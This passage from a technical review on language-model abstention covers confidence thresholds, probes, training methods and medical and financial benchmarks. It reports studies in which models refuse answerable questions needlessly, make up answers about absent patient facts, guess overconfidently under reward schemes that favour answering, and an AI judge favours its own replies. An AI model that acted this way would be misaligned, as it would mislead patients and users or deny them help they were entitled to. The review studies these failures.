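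Accuracy training can weaken the confidence signals that TAPS relies on. For Llama, it often made log-probability, P(True) and semantic entropy noticeably worse at ranking answers. Probes held up better because Zhang and colleagues fitted a new probe after training. They had thousands of marked answers from the same dataset as the test questions, and a medical developer would need clinicians to mark a comparable set. These experiments do not show whether a probe fitted on trivia would work on questions about doses.

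They also don't show that any of these methods can meet a strict error limit. At TruthRL's usual coverage, TAPS got between 11% and 39% of its answers wrong, depending on the model and dataset. The models in all these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, and most of the questions had short factual answers. Larger models know more and may rank their answers better, which would reduce both the errors and the number of correct answers lost by abstaining. They may also need less accuracy training, so the comparison with TruthRL could change in either direction.

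If a model is trained to answer every question and another company builds a product on it without the threshold, the product's users will receive every guess. Training the model to write "I don't know" gives users some protection against this.

As tested, the two alternatives also don't deal with missing information. A low confidence score can stop the chatbot from naming a dose, but the parent can't learn from the score that the chatbot needs the child's weight. A developer would therefore still need something like Liang and colleagues' reward for explaining what is missing.

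## Testing whether abstention carries over to unfamiliar questions

Most of the systems described so far learned when to abstain using questions about general knowledge or mathematics, where thousands of questions have agreed answers. A developer who wants to use one for medicine or finance needs to know how much of that learning carries over.

To test whether abstention carries over, the developer trains the model and tunes its threshold on one kind of question, then runs the system unchanged on another kind. Coverage, selective risk and over-abstention all matter on both kinds, because any one of them can look fine even if another is poor. The table gives invented results for 1,000 questions of each kind, with over-abstention as a share of the questions the model would have answered correctly.

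| | Right answers without abstention | Coverage | Selective risk | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, threshold tuned on them | 700 | 60% | 5% | 19% |
| Drug interactions, same threshold | 500 | 60% | 25% | 10% |
| Drug interactions, new threshold | 500 | 30% | 5% | 43% |

With the frozen threshold, coverage stays the same and over-abstention falls, but the answers are wrong five times as often. The last row shows that the confidence scores still rank answers well enough to meet a 5% limit, but meeting it requires withholding many correct answers.

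In this example, only the ranking carried over, not the threshold. A model trained to write "I don't know" combines a ranking and a threshold internally, so a developer can't easily tell which has failed or correct one alone.

### AbstentionBench and newer models

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on opinion, or concern facts that may have changed since training. Others lack a necessary detail or leave the user's intention unclear. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating its weight, the same detail missing from the parent's question about paracetamol. For mathematics and science, the researchers deleted everything before the final question in existing problems.

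Their main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstains. A model that always abstained would score 100%, so they also measured the share of abstentions that were justified, which was generally high. A small language model judged the replies and was right on 88% of a hand-marked sample. The definition of abstention it used includes caveats and expressions of uncertainty, so a reply that names a dose with a warning might count as abstaining.

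Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on MediQ, a medical set. Model size made little difference, and the Llama model with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the one with 8 billion. Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. When Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, the reasoning models' recall was 24% lower on average. It was lower even in mathematics and science, where the reasoning models were more accurate on answerable questions. They often wrote doubts into their reasoning and then gave a definite answer.

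The models in that study are now old, but *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models from six families still do worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. Like the earlier study, it attributes the gap to reasoning training.

Recent commercial models differ widely in how often they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight of them on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the options included the right answer, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Gemini models abstained on about 6% of questions, the Claude models on 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra on 63%. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only five percentage points on average. The only statistically significant increases were those of Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which were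 also the largest, at about 11 points each.

This test is harsh on a model that can't identify the correct answer, because such a model can't detect when that answer is missing and should abstain on both versions of the question. But Terra must have chosen a wrong option on at least about nine in ten of the altered questions. A high abstention rate doesn't prove good judgment either, since Astra's 63% may include many questions it would have answered correctly.

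### Rankings and thresholds

Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, tested whether a model could judge if a passage contained the answer to a question. Their simplest method averages the model's activations *h* over passages that contain the answer, does the same for passages that don't, and subtracts:

$$d = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{answer present}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{answer absent})$$

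The system scores each new passage as *d* · *h* and abstains when the score is low. The researchers compared this fixed direction with two methods that train the model to make the judgment. The table shows how often each was right for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over four datasets.

| Method | Tested on the dataset used to build it | Tested on the other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed direction | 82.5% | 80.2% |
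| Small trained network that edits activations | 84.2% | 67.8% |
| Fine-tuning with a small set of added weights | 91.2% | 68.9% |

The method that scored best on familiar data scored 22 points lower on unfamiliar data. Asking the untrained model whether the passage was sufficient scored 71.3% there, higher than either trained method.

However, this comparison favours the fixed direction. Its threshold was reset to the median score on each new dataset, while the trained methods kept their original decision rules. The median worked well because exactly half of the test questions were unanswerable. If only 10% of parents' questions lacked a necessary fact, a median threshold would withhold answers to at least 44% of the answerable ones.

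Another experiment by Luo and colleagues separates the ranking from the threshold more clearly. They trained a model to answer or abstain on MuSiQue, whose questions combine facts from several passages, and then tested it on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text. The model answered or abstained correctly 68.2% of the time. This rose to 74.4% when they used its probability of "cannot answer" as a score and reset the threshold. The AUROC of such scores was between 0.92 and 0.97, so much of the loss came from the threshold rather than the ranking. But an untrained model with a prompt allowing abstention reached 78.4% after the same adjustment, so the training made performance worse on HellaSwag.

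RLCR's stated confidence followed a similar pattern on unfamiliar questions, keeping its ranking but losing its calibration.

A frozen threshold can be too strict as well as too lenient. In Kotte's transfers between datasets, systems usually exceeded their error limit. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports thresholds that were too strict. With a threshold set on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, one model answered 28.8% of questions from the science test ARC, compared with 69.5% when the threshold was set on ARC itself. Qwen and Gemma models answered none. A threshold moved from Natural Questions to TriviaQA also produced no answers, which avoids errors but makes the system useless.

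In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe trained on one set of mathematics problems would work on another. The probe estimates, at each point in a model's reasoning, how likely the final answer is to be right, and the system stops when the estimate is too low. A probe trained on school problems from GSM8K worked almost as well on competition problems from OlympiadBench as a probe trained on OlympiadBench itself. Transfer in the other direction reduced performance slightly more, but the transferred probe still beat every other method they tried.

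They set thresholds to withhold a chosen share of questions, so only the ranking of the questions matters. But withholding the same share can leave different error rates on different sets of questions. On GSM8K, after withholding 10% of answers, both models were correct on about 92% of the rest. One of them, a Qwen model, solves 43% of the competition problems, so withholding 10% there could raise its accuracy to only 48%, even with a perfect ranking.

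### One example or thousands

Evidence about abstention learned through training conflicts more sharply. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on TimeQA, a set of questions about who did what at a particular time, some with no valid answer. They then tested the models on subjects that don't involve time. The table shows the models' abstentions on SQuAD, where the passage may not contain the answer, after training on the easier part of TimeQA.

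| Model and training | Abstentions on 1,531 unanswerable questions | Abstentions on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 1,266 | 1,047 |
| 1.5B, supervised fine-tuning | 1,052 | 665 |
| 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 4 |
| 7B, before training | 193 | 19 |
| 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 1,062 | 330 |

Reinforcement learning almost eliminated abstention, justified or not. Supervised fine-tuning helped the 7B model on SQuAD, but on HellaSwag it added 26 justified abstentions and 90 needless ones.

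The reward probably explains much of the overconfidence. In its main version, an exactly right answer earned 2 points, a justified abstention earned 1, and any error earned nothing. Only 12.4% of the easier training questions were unanswerable. Ignoring partial credit, a model that couldn't identify those questions would average 0.124 points per question by always abstaining and 1.75*a* by always answering, where *a* is its accuracy on answerable questions. Always answering therefore scores higher once *a* exceeds about 7%. When Zhou and colleagues raised the unanswerable share to 50%, the break-even accuracy by the same calculation rose to 50%, and the model began always abstaining.

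In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) got a much better result by training on a single arithmetic problem. The problem is to find the cost of a 36-minute payphone call when the price drops to $0.20 a minute after 16 minutes and the initial price is not given. A frozen copy of the model receives an extra instruction to answer if the information allows it and otherwise abstain. The model being trained writes replies without that instruction, and training moves its word probabilities towards the copy's. Li and Gu trained Qwen3-4B for ten updates on this problem, then tested it on 744 questions in mathematics, history and science.

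| | Abstention on unanswerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions | Needless abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0% |
| Instruction in the prompt, no training | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| One pass through 1,120 problems | 76.7% | 90.0% | 0.9% |
| Ten updates on the payphone problem | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |

Restoring the missing price to the training problem removed the benefit, so the benefit came from the missing information rather than the problem's subject. An example with no numbers, about an unnamed option chosen under an unstated rule, raised abstention on unanswerable questions to 81.7%.

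One example was enough because the model could already spot most of the gaps. Before training, its reasoning identified the problem in 316 of 404 unanswerable questions, but it still answered 43% of those. After training, that figure fell to 4.5%. A probe separated answerable from unanswerable questions equally well before and after training.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, found the same gap between recognising a fault and acting on it in five reasoning models. By the end of the models' reasoning, probes could usually distinguish answerable from unanswerable mathematics problems with more than 80% accuracy. When the researchers monitored this signal and intervened during reasoning, one 7B model's abstention rate on unanswerable problems rose from 21% to 74%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell by only about 2 points.

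### Missing facts and missing knowledge

Li and Gu succeeded with questions that leave out necessary facts. A model can detect such a gap by checking whether the text supplies everything a calculation needs, and this check is much the same in arithmetic and history. Recognizing that it has not learned a particular drug interaction is a different task, because the question can look normal. The evidence that this second ability carries over is narrower. Davidov and colleagues' probe predicted the model's own errors, but it transferred only from one kind of mathematics to another.

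This difference cannot explain the whole conflict. Zhou and colleagues trained on passages without a valid answer and tested on SQuAD passages that also lacked one, yet reinforcement learning still removed nearly all abstention. Their reward and mix of questions better explain that failure. The models also differed, since Li and Gu started with reasoning models that already abstained more often when instructed to.

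Learning to recognise missing facts can also interfere with a model's ability to recognise its own errors. Li and Gu report that training for longer on a single missing-fact problem gradually increases needless abstention on hard science questions, where a model can mistake a gap in its own knowledge for a fact missing from the question. A useful experiment would train one model only on missing facts, then measure separately how well it recognises missing facts and its own errors in a new subject.

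Missing facts may be harder to notice in medicine and finance. Anyone who can do the payphone sum can see that a price is missing. But the 56-year-old's question about withdrawing retirement savings looks complete unless the reader knows that the penalty depends on the type of account. A model that has learned to abstain when it notices a missing fact will still answer this question if it doesn't know that tax rule.

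### What to refit in a new subject

Developers should always refit the abstention threshold when a model moves to a new subject. Unlabelled questions are enough to set coverage (the share of questions the model answers), but controlling selective risk (the error rate among those answers) requires marked answers from the new subject. ExAUL stayed close to its error limit after switching to medical exam questions because it kept adjusting its threshold in response to feedback.

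The confidence score may still work on unfamiliar questions, and developers can use the same marked answers to check. In Luo and colleagues' tests across five datasets, the fixed direction had an average AUROC of about 0.88 on unfamiliar data with the 7B model. With the 1.5B model, the average was 0.74 and the worst result was 0.465, slightly worse than chance. Developers who find a similar drop should refit the score before choosing a threshold.

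Developers need to test a model's abstention separately on answerable and unanswerable questions. Luo and colleagues' 1.5B-parameter model abstained on only 8% of unanswerable HellaSwag questions after training on one dataset, and on 70% of answerable ones after training on another. If a model abstains too rarely or too often, but its probability of abstaining is still generally higher for unanswerable questions, a developer can set a threshold on that probability instead of retraining the model.

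Where retraining is necessary, the variety of training examples may matter more than their number. When Luo and colleagues drew the same number of examples from two datasets instead of one, the 7B model's needless abstention on HellaSwag fell from 27% to 10%. Training examples for a financial chatbot should include questions like the 56-year-old's, where only someone who knows the rules would notice that a fact is missing.

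## Testing abstention on medical questions

A medical chatbot must handle both missing patient information and gaps in its own knowledge. Most researchers test for both with exam questions, because these have agreed answers and are easy to alter. They can delete a symptom, remove the right option or add "I don't know" to the choices, then see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Removing a fact and adding an abstain option

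Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, introduce a benchmark called MedAbstain. It uses 1,007 questions from MedQA, the set based on US licensing exams, and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical reasoning questions. Each question has four versions:

1. The original question.
2. The original question with an extra option to abstain, placed at random among the others.
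3. The question with one key fact removed.
4. The question with the fact removed and the abstain option added.

GPT-4.1-mini listed the important details in each question, picked the one whose absence would make the known answer hardest to reach, and rewrote the question without it. The original answer still counted as correct.

The researchers measured uncertainty with conformal sets, which contain every option the model can't rule out at a chosen error limit, here 10%. A larger average set means more uncertainty. Calculating the sets requires the probability of each option, which OpenAI does not release for its reasoning models, so the study leaves out o4 and similar models.

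The table gives average set sizes on MedQA when models answered directly, without examples or step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Original | Abstain option added | Fact removed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.94 | 2.05 | 2.65 | 2.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.32 | 2.70 | 2.74 | 3.48 |
| Phi-4 | 2.06 | 2.50 | 2.71 | 3.48 |
| GPT-4o | 2.54 | 2.95 | 3.08 | 3.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.26 | 4.59 | 3.73 | 4.68 |
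| MedGemma-4B | 3.39 | 4.29 | 3.69 | 4.78 |

Machcha and colleagues conclude that offering a way to abstain raises uncertainty far more than removing a fact does. That is true of the typical model they tested, but many of those models were small. Removing the fact had the larger effect on the four most accurate models in this setting (the first four rows).

Part of the abstain option's effect also comes from allowing a set to hold one more item. When GPT-4.1-nano reasoned step by step on MedQA, its sets contained all five options without the abstain option and all six with it. By this measure, its uncertainty rose by one, although it ruled out no options in either case.

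A more direct check is whether models choose the abstain option more often once the fact is gone.

| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Abstention, all facts present | Abstention, fact removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 38% | 49% |
| Qwen3-14B | 48% | 22% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% | 13% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71% | 3% | 4% |
| Phi-4 | 69% | 1% | 3% |
| MedGemma-4B | 53% | 1% | 1% |

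Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 38% of the complete questions, so most of its abstentions on incomplete ones probably had little to do with the missing fact. Llama and Phi-4 rarely abstained. MedGemma, a version of Gemma tuned for medicine, answered 53% of questions correctly, compared with 39% for the ordinary Gemma model of the same size, but was no better at abstaining.

The published abstention rate for every GPT model is zero in every condition, which may be a recording error. Adding the abstain option lowered GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy from 54% to 41%, which is hard to explain if the model never chose it. Some other results also look wrong. Several GPT figures for step-by-step reasoning are identical for complete and incomplete questions. A comparison of Qwen models with "thinking" on and off includes Qwen2.5 models, which have no such mode. The "thinking" accuracies in that comparison on the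 original AMBOSS questions match the average of the same models' scores with and without worked examples.

The sets grow when a fact is removed, so the models' probabilities do respond to missing information. But this may happen only because the question has become harder, not because the model has detected that anything is missing. A developer could still use the signal by setting a threshold on those probabilities, but would get little benefit from it by relying on the model to choose "abstain".

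A small human evaluation supports this. Annotators judged that a clinician would abstain on 38 of 49 incomplete questions. The Qwen models tested abstained on five of those 38 (13%) and on two of the other 11 (18%). Machcha and colleagues take this to mean that models rarely abstain unnecessarily, but the models abstained no more often when abstention was justified.

A model can still reach the exam's answer after a key fact is removed from the question. On MedQA, GPT-4.1 chose that answer 69% of the time, compared with 82% with the complete question. It might have memorised some of these public questions, but its accuracy on the private AMBOSS questions fell by a similar amount, from 76% to 60%. A model that abstained on every incomplete question would therefore lose many points. A clinician might still want it to abstain, because a diagnosis that matches the answer key may not be justified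 by the symptoms given.

### Abstain-R1 on medical questions

Training can make a model much more likely to abstain when clinical details are missing. Abstain-R1, the small model that Liang and colleagues rewarded for explaining what a question lacked, gave these results on the medical part of their test:

| | Accuracy on answerable questions | Needless abstention | Abstention on unanswerable questions | Unanswerable questions correctly explained |
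|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 39% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Abstain-R1 | 43% | 11% | 53% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79% | 1% | 15% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91% | 1% | 21% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91% | 1% | 14% | 14% |

One question describes a 67-year-old woman with worsening sight but omits how the loss began and which part of her vision it affects. The baseline models, including DeepSeek-V3 and the untrained 3B model, tended to assume the missing details and choose a diagnosis. Abstain-R1 abstained and pointed out that several causes remained possible.

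This test doesn't cleanly show whether abstention carries over to medicine, because the worked examples in the first stage of training included questions from MediQ, the same dataset that supplied the medical test questions. Only the later reinforcement learning stage used mathematics problems alone. Retraining without the medical examples in the first stage and repeating the test would show how much of the improvement depended on them.

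Abstain-R1 learned to spot missing details, but it still lacked the medical knowledge to answer complete questions reliably. Of every 100 answerable questions, it got 43 right, abstained on 11 and got 46 wrong, so 52% of the answers it gave were wrong (its selective risk). If half of a clinic's questions were unanswerable, Abstain-R1 would give 93 unsupported or wrong answers per 200 questions. DeepSeek-V3 would give 87, along with more than twice as many right answers as Abstain-R1.

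### How well confidence works in medicine

*Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (2023) reported an experiment in which Flan-PaLM, a Google model, answered each MedQA question 41 times, and agreement between the answers served as the confidence score. Withholding the 45% of answers with the lowest confidence raised accuracy from about 68% to 82.5%, but also discarded about a third of the right answers.

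Newer models have much more medical knowledge. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol in September 2026 and asked it to give a probability for each answer option. The test included exam questions from MetaMedQA, some of them unanswerable; questions from PubMedQA about what a research abstract shows, with its conclusions removed; and difficult published cases from DiagnosisArena. The table shows what would happen if a system gave only the answers with a stated probability of at least 90%.

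| Test | Accuracy without abstention | Coverage | Selective risk | Right answers withheld | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMedQA | 82.7% | 93% | 14% | 3% | 0.80 |
| PubMedQA | 78.2% | 74% | 14% | 18% | 0.73 |
| DiagnosisArena | 82.4% | 71% | 9% | 21% | 0.77 |

The same threshold has quite different effects even within medicine. On MetaMedQA it removes few errors, because the model gives nearly every answer a very high probability. Answering only the most confident 53% of those questions would reduce selective risk to about 6%, but it would also withhold roughly 40% of the right answers. A fixed threshold can't adapt to such differences, whereas ExAUL's threshold did adapt on MedQA.

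On MetaMedQA, 62% of GPT-6 Sol's errors came from questions it should have declined. Griot and colleagues created this benchmark in 2025 by altering MedQA questions and adding others about a fictional organ. Every question has four ordinary options plus "None of the above" and "I don't know / cannot answer" (*Medmarks*, 2026). The last option is correct for 162 of the 1,373 questions, but GPT-6 Sol chose it for only 14. On the other 1,211 questions, it was right about 93% of the time.

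*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reports a much better result for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, which recognised 56% of the unknown-answer questions on the same benchmark. Even GPT-4.1-nano recognised 26%. But the models in that experiment also had to judge whether they needed more information, which may have reminded them that a question could be unanswerable. Because the prompt may affect the result, the gap doesn't show that GPT-6 Sol is worse at abstaining, and developers should measure abstention with the prompt that patients will encounter.

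*When Confidence Fails* (2026) ran a related test using questions whose options did not include the correct answer. GPT-4o chose "insufficient information" in 38% of cases, GPT-4o-mini in 37%, and open models much less often. The test does not separate recognizing that the patient's details are insufficient from recognizing that the right diagnosis is not listed, and the details may be sufficient even when it is not.

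Better calibration may not make a model better at abstaining. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho also tested Jev, a model that gives probabilities for a fixed list of options instead of writing text. Jev was better calibrated on MetaMedQA, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.063 compared with 0.146 for GPT-6 Sol. Yet when both models answered a similar share of questions, GPT-6 Sol was at least as accurate. Jev chose "I don't know" for only 10.5% of the unknown-answer questions.

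Calibration also differs between medical specialties. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, asked six models 100 questions from each of 20 specialties and then asked how certain they were of each answer.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
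| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |

Averaged across the models, the error ranged from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. Boie and colleagues suggest that the reference answers in preventive medicine may be more ambiguous, but they did not test this. A hospital that tuned its abstention threshold on dermatology questions could let through too many wrong answers about vaccination or screening.

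These figures show little about how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) tested this directly on cases where the diagnosis was either probable Alzheimer's disease or cognitive problems caused by depression. Confidence was somewhat informative, but newer GPT models were not consistently better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

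Script concordance tests examine how far a new finding should change a doctor's mind. A question might describe a feverish child with suspected flu, add that the child has a stiff neck, and ask whether flu is now more or less likely. PCMedProject's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* describes a 2025 benchmark by McCoy and colleagues with 750 such questions from ten datasets. AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* reports that models often did worse than senior residents because they were overconfident. Those models are now old, but a chatbot that reacts too strongly to one symptom may also stop asking questions too early.

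### Asking another question

A chatbot that lacks a fact can often ask for it. In 2024, Li, Balachandran and colleagues introduced MediQ, which turns medical exam questions into conversations. One model plays the patient and has the full case description. The other starts with little information and decides at each turn whether to ask the patient a question or answer the exam question. Simply prompting models to ask questions made their answers worse. Better confidence estimates helped them decide when to keep asking, but they still did worse than models that had the full case from the start.

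Before deciding whether a model has enough information to answer, KnowGuard (Dang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) searches for evidence in an external medical knowledge graph, a network of linked facts about diseases and symptoms. This could help the model detect missing details that it hasn't learned are important.

Chow's rule extends naturally to asking. Let a wrong answer cost 1, abstaining cost *c* and a question cost *d*. If the model's chance of being right is *p* now and *p*′ after the reply, asking is worthwhile when

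$$d + \text{average of } \min(c,\,1-p') \;<\; \min(c,\,1-p)$$

Suppose a chatbot is 60% sure that the parent's child needs 5 ml, because it doesn't know the strength of the syrup. Abstaining costs 0.10 and asking costs 0.02. If 70% of parents can read the strength off the bottle, and the chatbot is then 99% sure, the average cost of asking is

$$0.02 + 0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.10 = 0.057$$

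This is lower than the loss from abstaining straight away (0.10) or guessing (0.40). The chatbot still abstains if the parent can't find the bottle.

The calculation depends on the reply making the answer more accurate, not just making the model more willing to answer. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave Qwen, Gemini and GPT models 200 sets of clinical evidence and let them make a diagnosis, request information or hand the case to a clinician. The models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 cases. Yang and Wu also compared the effects of well-chosen and random extra information on Qwen. The choice of information had a clearer effect on whether Qwen then made a diagnosis than on whether the diagnosis was right.

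Longer conversations can also create problems. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) includes 1,500 questions about facts that don't appear in a patient's records, so the right response is always "insufficient information". The table shows how often four models gave that response.

| Model | No patient information | Most recent visit only | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 36% | 88% | 70% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 90% | 70% |
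| Claude Haiku | 0% | 99% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet | 20% | 93% | 75% |

Sonnet made up an answer to 7% of the questions when given only the latest visit, and to 25% when given the full history. More text may give a model more details that look relevant. The full history might well help a model with answerable questions, but the test doesn't include any.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests open-ended conversation more broadly. It has 5,000 health conversations, and doctors wrote the criteria for grading each reply. Some conversations test whether a model seeks missing context or responds appropriately to uncertainty, while others cover topics such as emergency referrals. The overall score combines results from all of these and also counts accuracy, completeness and clarity, so a high score doesn't show that a model asks for missing facts.

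Afrasyab (2026) tested that ability more directly in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, using 50 HealthBench conversations. He deleted the second half of the user's last message and gave the rest to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A reply passed if it acknowledged the gap, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a clarifying question.

The pass rate depended heavily on who graded the replies. On a sample of 50 replies, the four judge models passed between 66% and 84%, while two independent clinicians passed 52% and 70%. As a judge, GPT-5.5 also favoured its own replies by about 10 percentage points after allowing for its general leniency, enough to change which model seemed safest.

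The deletions were crude, and 24 of the 33 altered messages behind the sample broke off mid-word, which may have made the gap obvious. Afrasyab judged that 14 could still be answered, and seven were requests such as rewriting a text. When he kept only replies to clinical questions that had lost necessary information, the AI judges passed 79% of them on average, but the stricter clinician passed 46%. A developer who uses an AI judge to reward good clarifying questions could therefore train a model to give replies that doctors consider overconfident.

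### What exam questions leave out

Declining to answer can delay a patient's care, a risk that doesn't arise when an exam candidate skips a question. Suppose the parent asks about the dose and mentions that the child is hard to wake. A chatbot that only says it can't recommend a dose is right to abstain on that question, but it fails the family by not telling them that the child needs urgent care, which it can do without knowing the diagnosis.

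In a 2026 test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. It told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. Tests of medical abstention should therefore score advice about urgency separately from the diagnosis, because a single reward of zero for "I don't know" would give a missed emergency the same score as an unanswered trivia question.

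Exam questions also tend to cover subjects on which doctors agree. In practice, the evidence for a treatment may be weak or contradictory, and the useful answer is that nobody knows whether it works. PubMedQA comes closest to testing this, because "maybe" is the correct answer when a study is inconclusive. GPT-6 Sol chose "maybe" for only 14 of 55 such questions. A confidence threshold might withhold some of the other 41 answers, but patients would learn more from being told that the evidence is unclear.

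Exam questions also include the relevant details, and even MedAbstain removes only one of them. Patients may leave out a symptom because it is embarrassing or because they don't know it matters. Bean and colleagues studied this difference in 2025 with 1,298 people in the UK. Given full descriptions of ten medical scenarios, chatbots identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time. When people acted out the same scenarios and consulted the chatbots, they identified one in only about a third of cases. The drop came partly from incomplete descriptions and partly from how people used the replies, so better abstention could prevent only part of it.

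### Legal limits on medical advice

A chatbot may also have to decline because the law does not allow it to do a clinician's job. An Illinois law passed in August 2025 prohibits AI systems from providing therapy, although licensed professionals may still use them for administrative work. A California law in force since January 2026 bars AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional.

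US federal law exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device if they can review the reasons for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients. Whether a chatbot counts as a device depends largely on its intended use, so a product sold for diagnosis faces stricter rules than a general assistant that users happen to ask about a rash. Boie and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

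These laws don't set how confident a model must be before it names a dose or a diagnosis, so developers still have to choose a threshold.

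## Testing abstention on financial questions

How a system should abstain depends on why it cannot answer. In finance, a company may never have published the figure, a calculation may be missing an assumption, nobody may be able to predict the outcome, or the right answer may depend on the person asking.

| Kind of question | Example | A good abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Fact in a filing | What profit margin did a company make on one product? | Tells the user that the filing does not give the figure |
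| Calculation | What will this bond return over six months? | Names the missing assumption, such as the change in interest rates |
| Forecast | Will this share beat the market next year? | Explains that nobody can predict this reliably |
| Personal recommendation | How much of my savings should I put in stocks? | Asks for the facts that the recommendation depends on |

*DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) includes a question of the first kind, about Qualcomm's gross margin on a single AI chip in its 2024 financial year. Qualcomm does not report this figure, and shipments are too small for outsiders to work it out. An answer of "not available" with a justification scores 1 point, a wide range with an explicit method scores 0.5, and any exact number scores 0.

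With forecasts, no document or follow-up question would supply the answer, so a test without a penalty for errors rewards pure guesswork.

### What to ask before making a recommendation

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) write that a suitable investment recommendation must reflect the client's risk tolerance, age, income, investment horizon and need for ready cash. The client's debts matter too. In an invented example, a 35-year-old with $30,000 in a savings account asks a chatbot how much of it to put in stocks.

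| What to ask first | The user's answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| When will you need the money? | $13,000 for a house deposit in 18 months | Stocks could fall sharply by then, so this stays in savings |
| What do you owe, and at what interest rate? | $8,000 on a credit card at 22% | Paying it off saves about $1,760 a year |
| How steady is your income, and what would you live on if it stopped? | Freelance work and no other savings; three months' costs come to $9,000 | This stays in savings as a reserve |
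| How large a loss could you accept? | A fall of 30% | This matters only for money that is left over |

The first three answers account for the whole $30,000, so none of it should go into stocks yet, no matter how willing the user is to take risks. If the user won't discuss debts, the chatbot should not name a percentage, but it can still explain why people usually pay off high-interest debt before investing.

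### RealFin and its missing assumptions

Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RealFin*, tested 15 models on 2,020 multiple-choice questions. The English ones resemble exams for investment analysts and the Chinese ones exams for accountants. In 1,178 of them, the question is complete. To make the other 842, annotators removed at least one of four kinds of condition:

- the economic background, such as expected inflation
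- the method that links the given figures to the answer, such as the model for valuing a share
- a constraint, such as the terms of a loan agreement
- the rulebook, such as which accounting standards apply

A third version replaces the original right answer with "none of the above". The table gives average scores, calculated from the paper's results for each model.

| Models | English: complete | Condition missing | None of the above | Chinese: complete | Condition missing | None of the above |
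|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five general-purpose | 78% | 88% | 66% | 76% | 81% | 40% |
| Five finance-specific (four in Chinese) | 35% | 53% | 52% | 7% | 53% | 53% |
| Five reasoning | 76% | 83% | 81% | 39% | 77% | 75% |

Two weak models pull down the finance average. FinGPT got 2% of the complete English questions right, while XuanYuan3-70B got 58%.

Most of Dai and colleagues' scores rise when conditions are missing, although they report consistent drops. On the English questions, 13 of 15 models did better with a condition missing, including GPT-OSS-120B, which went from 78.4% to 89.1%. On the Chinese questions, 10 of 14 did better. Only DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 did worse in both languages.

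The scoring explains why removing a condition from a question need not lower a model's score. The altered questions kept the original answer key, and the prompt required the models to answer with option letters only. A model that replied that the question lacked information would have lost the point, but it could earn the point by assuming the condition that the original question had stated.

One auditing question, for example, does not specify which standards apply. When asked in English, GPT-5.1-mini assumed the international standard and chose the two options in the answer key, with 85% confidence. When asked in Chinese, it chose all four options, with 91% confidence. It made an unsupported assumption both times, but only its English answer was marked correct.

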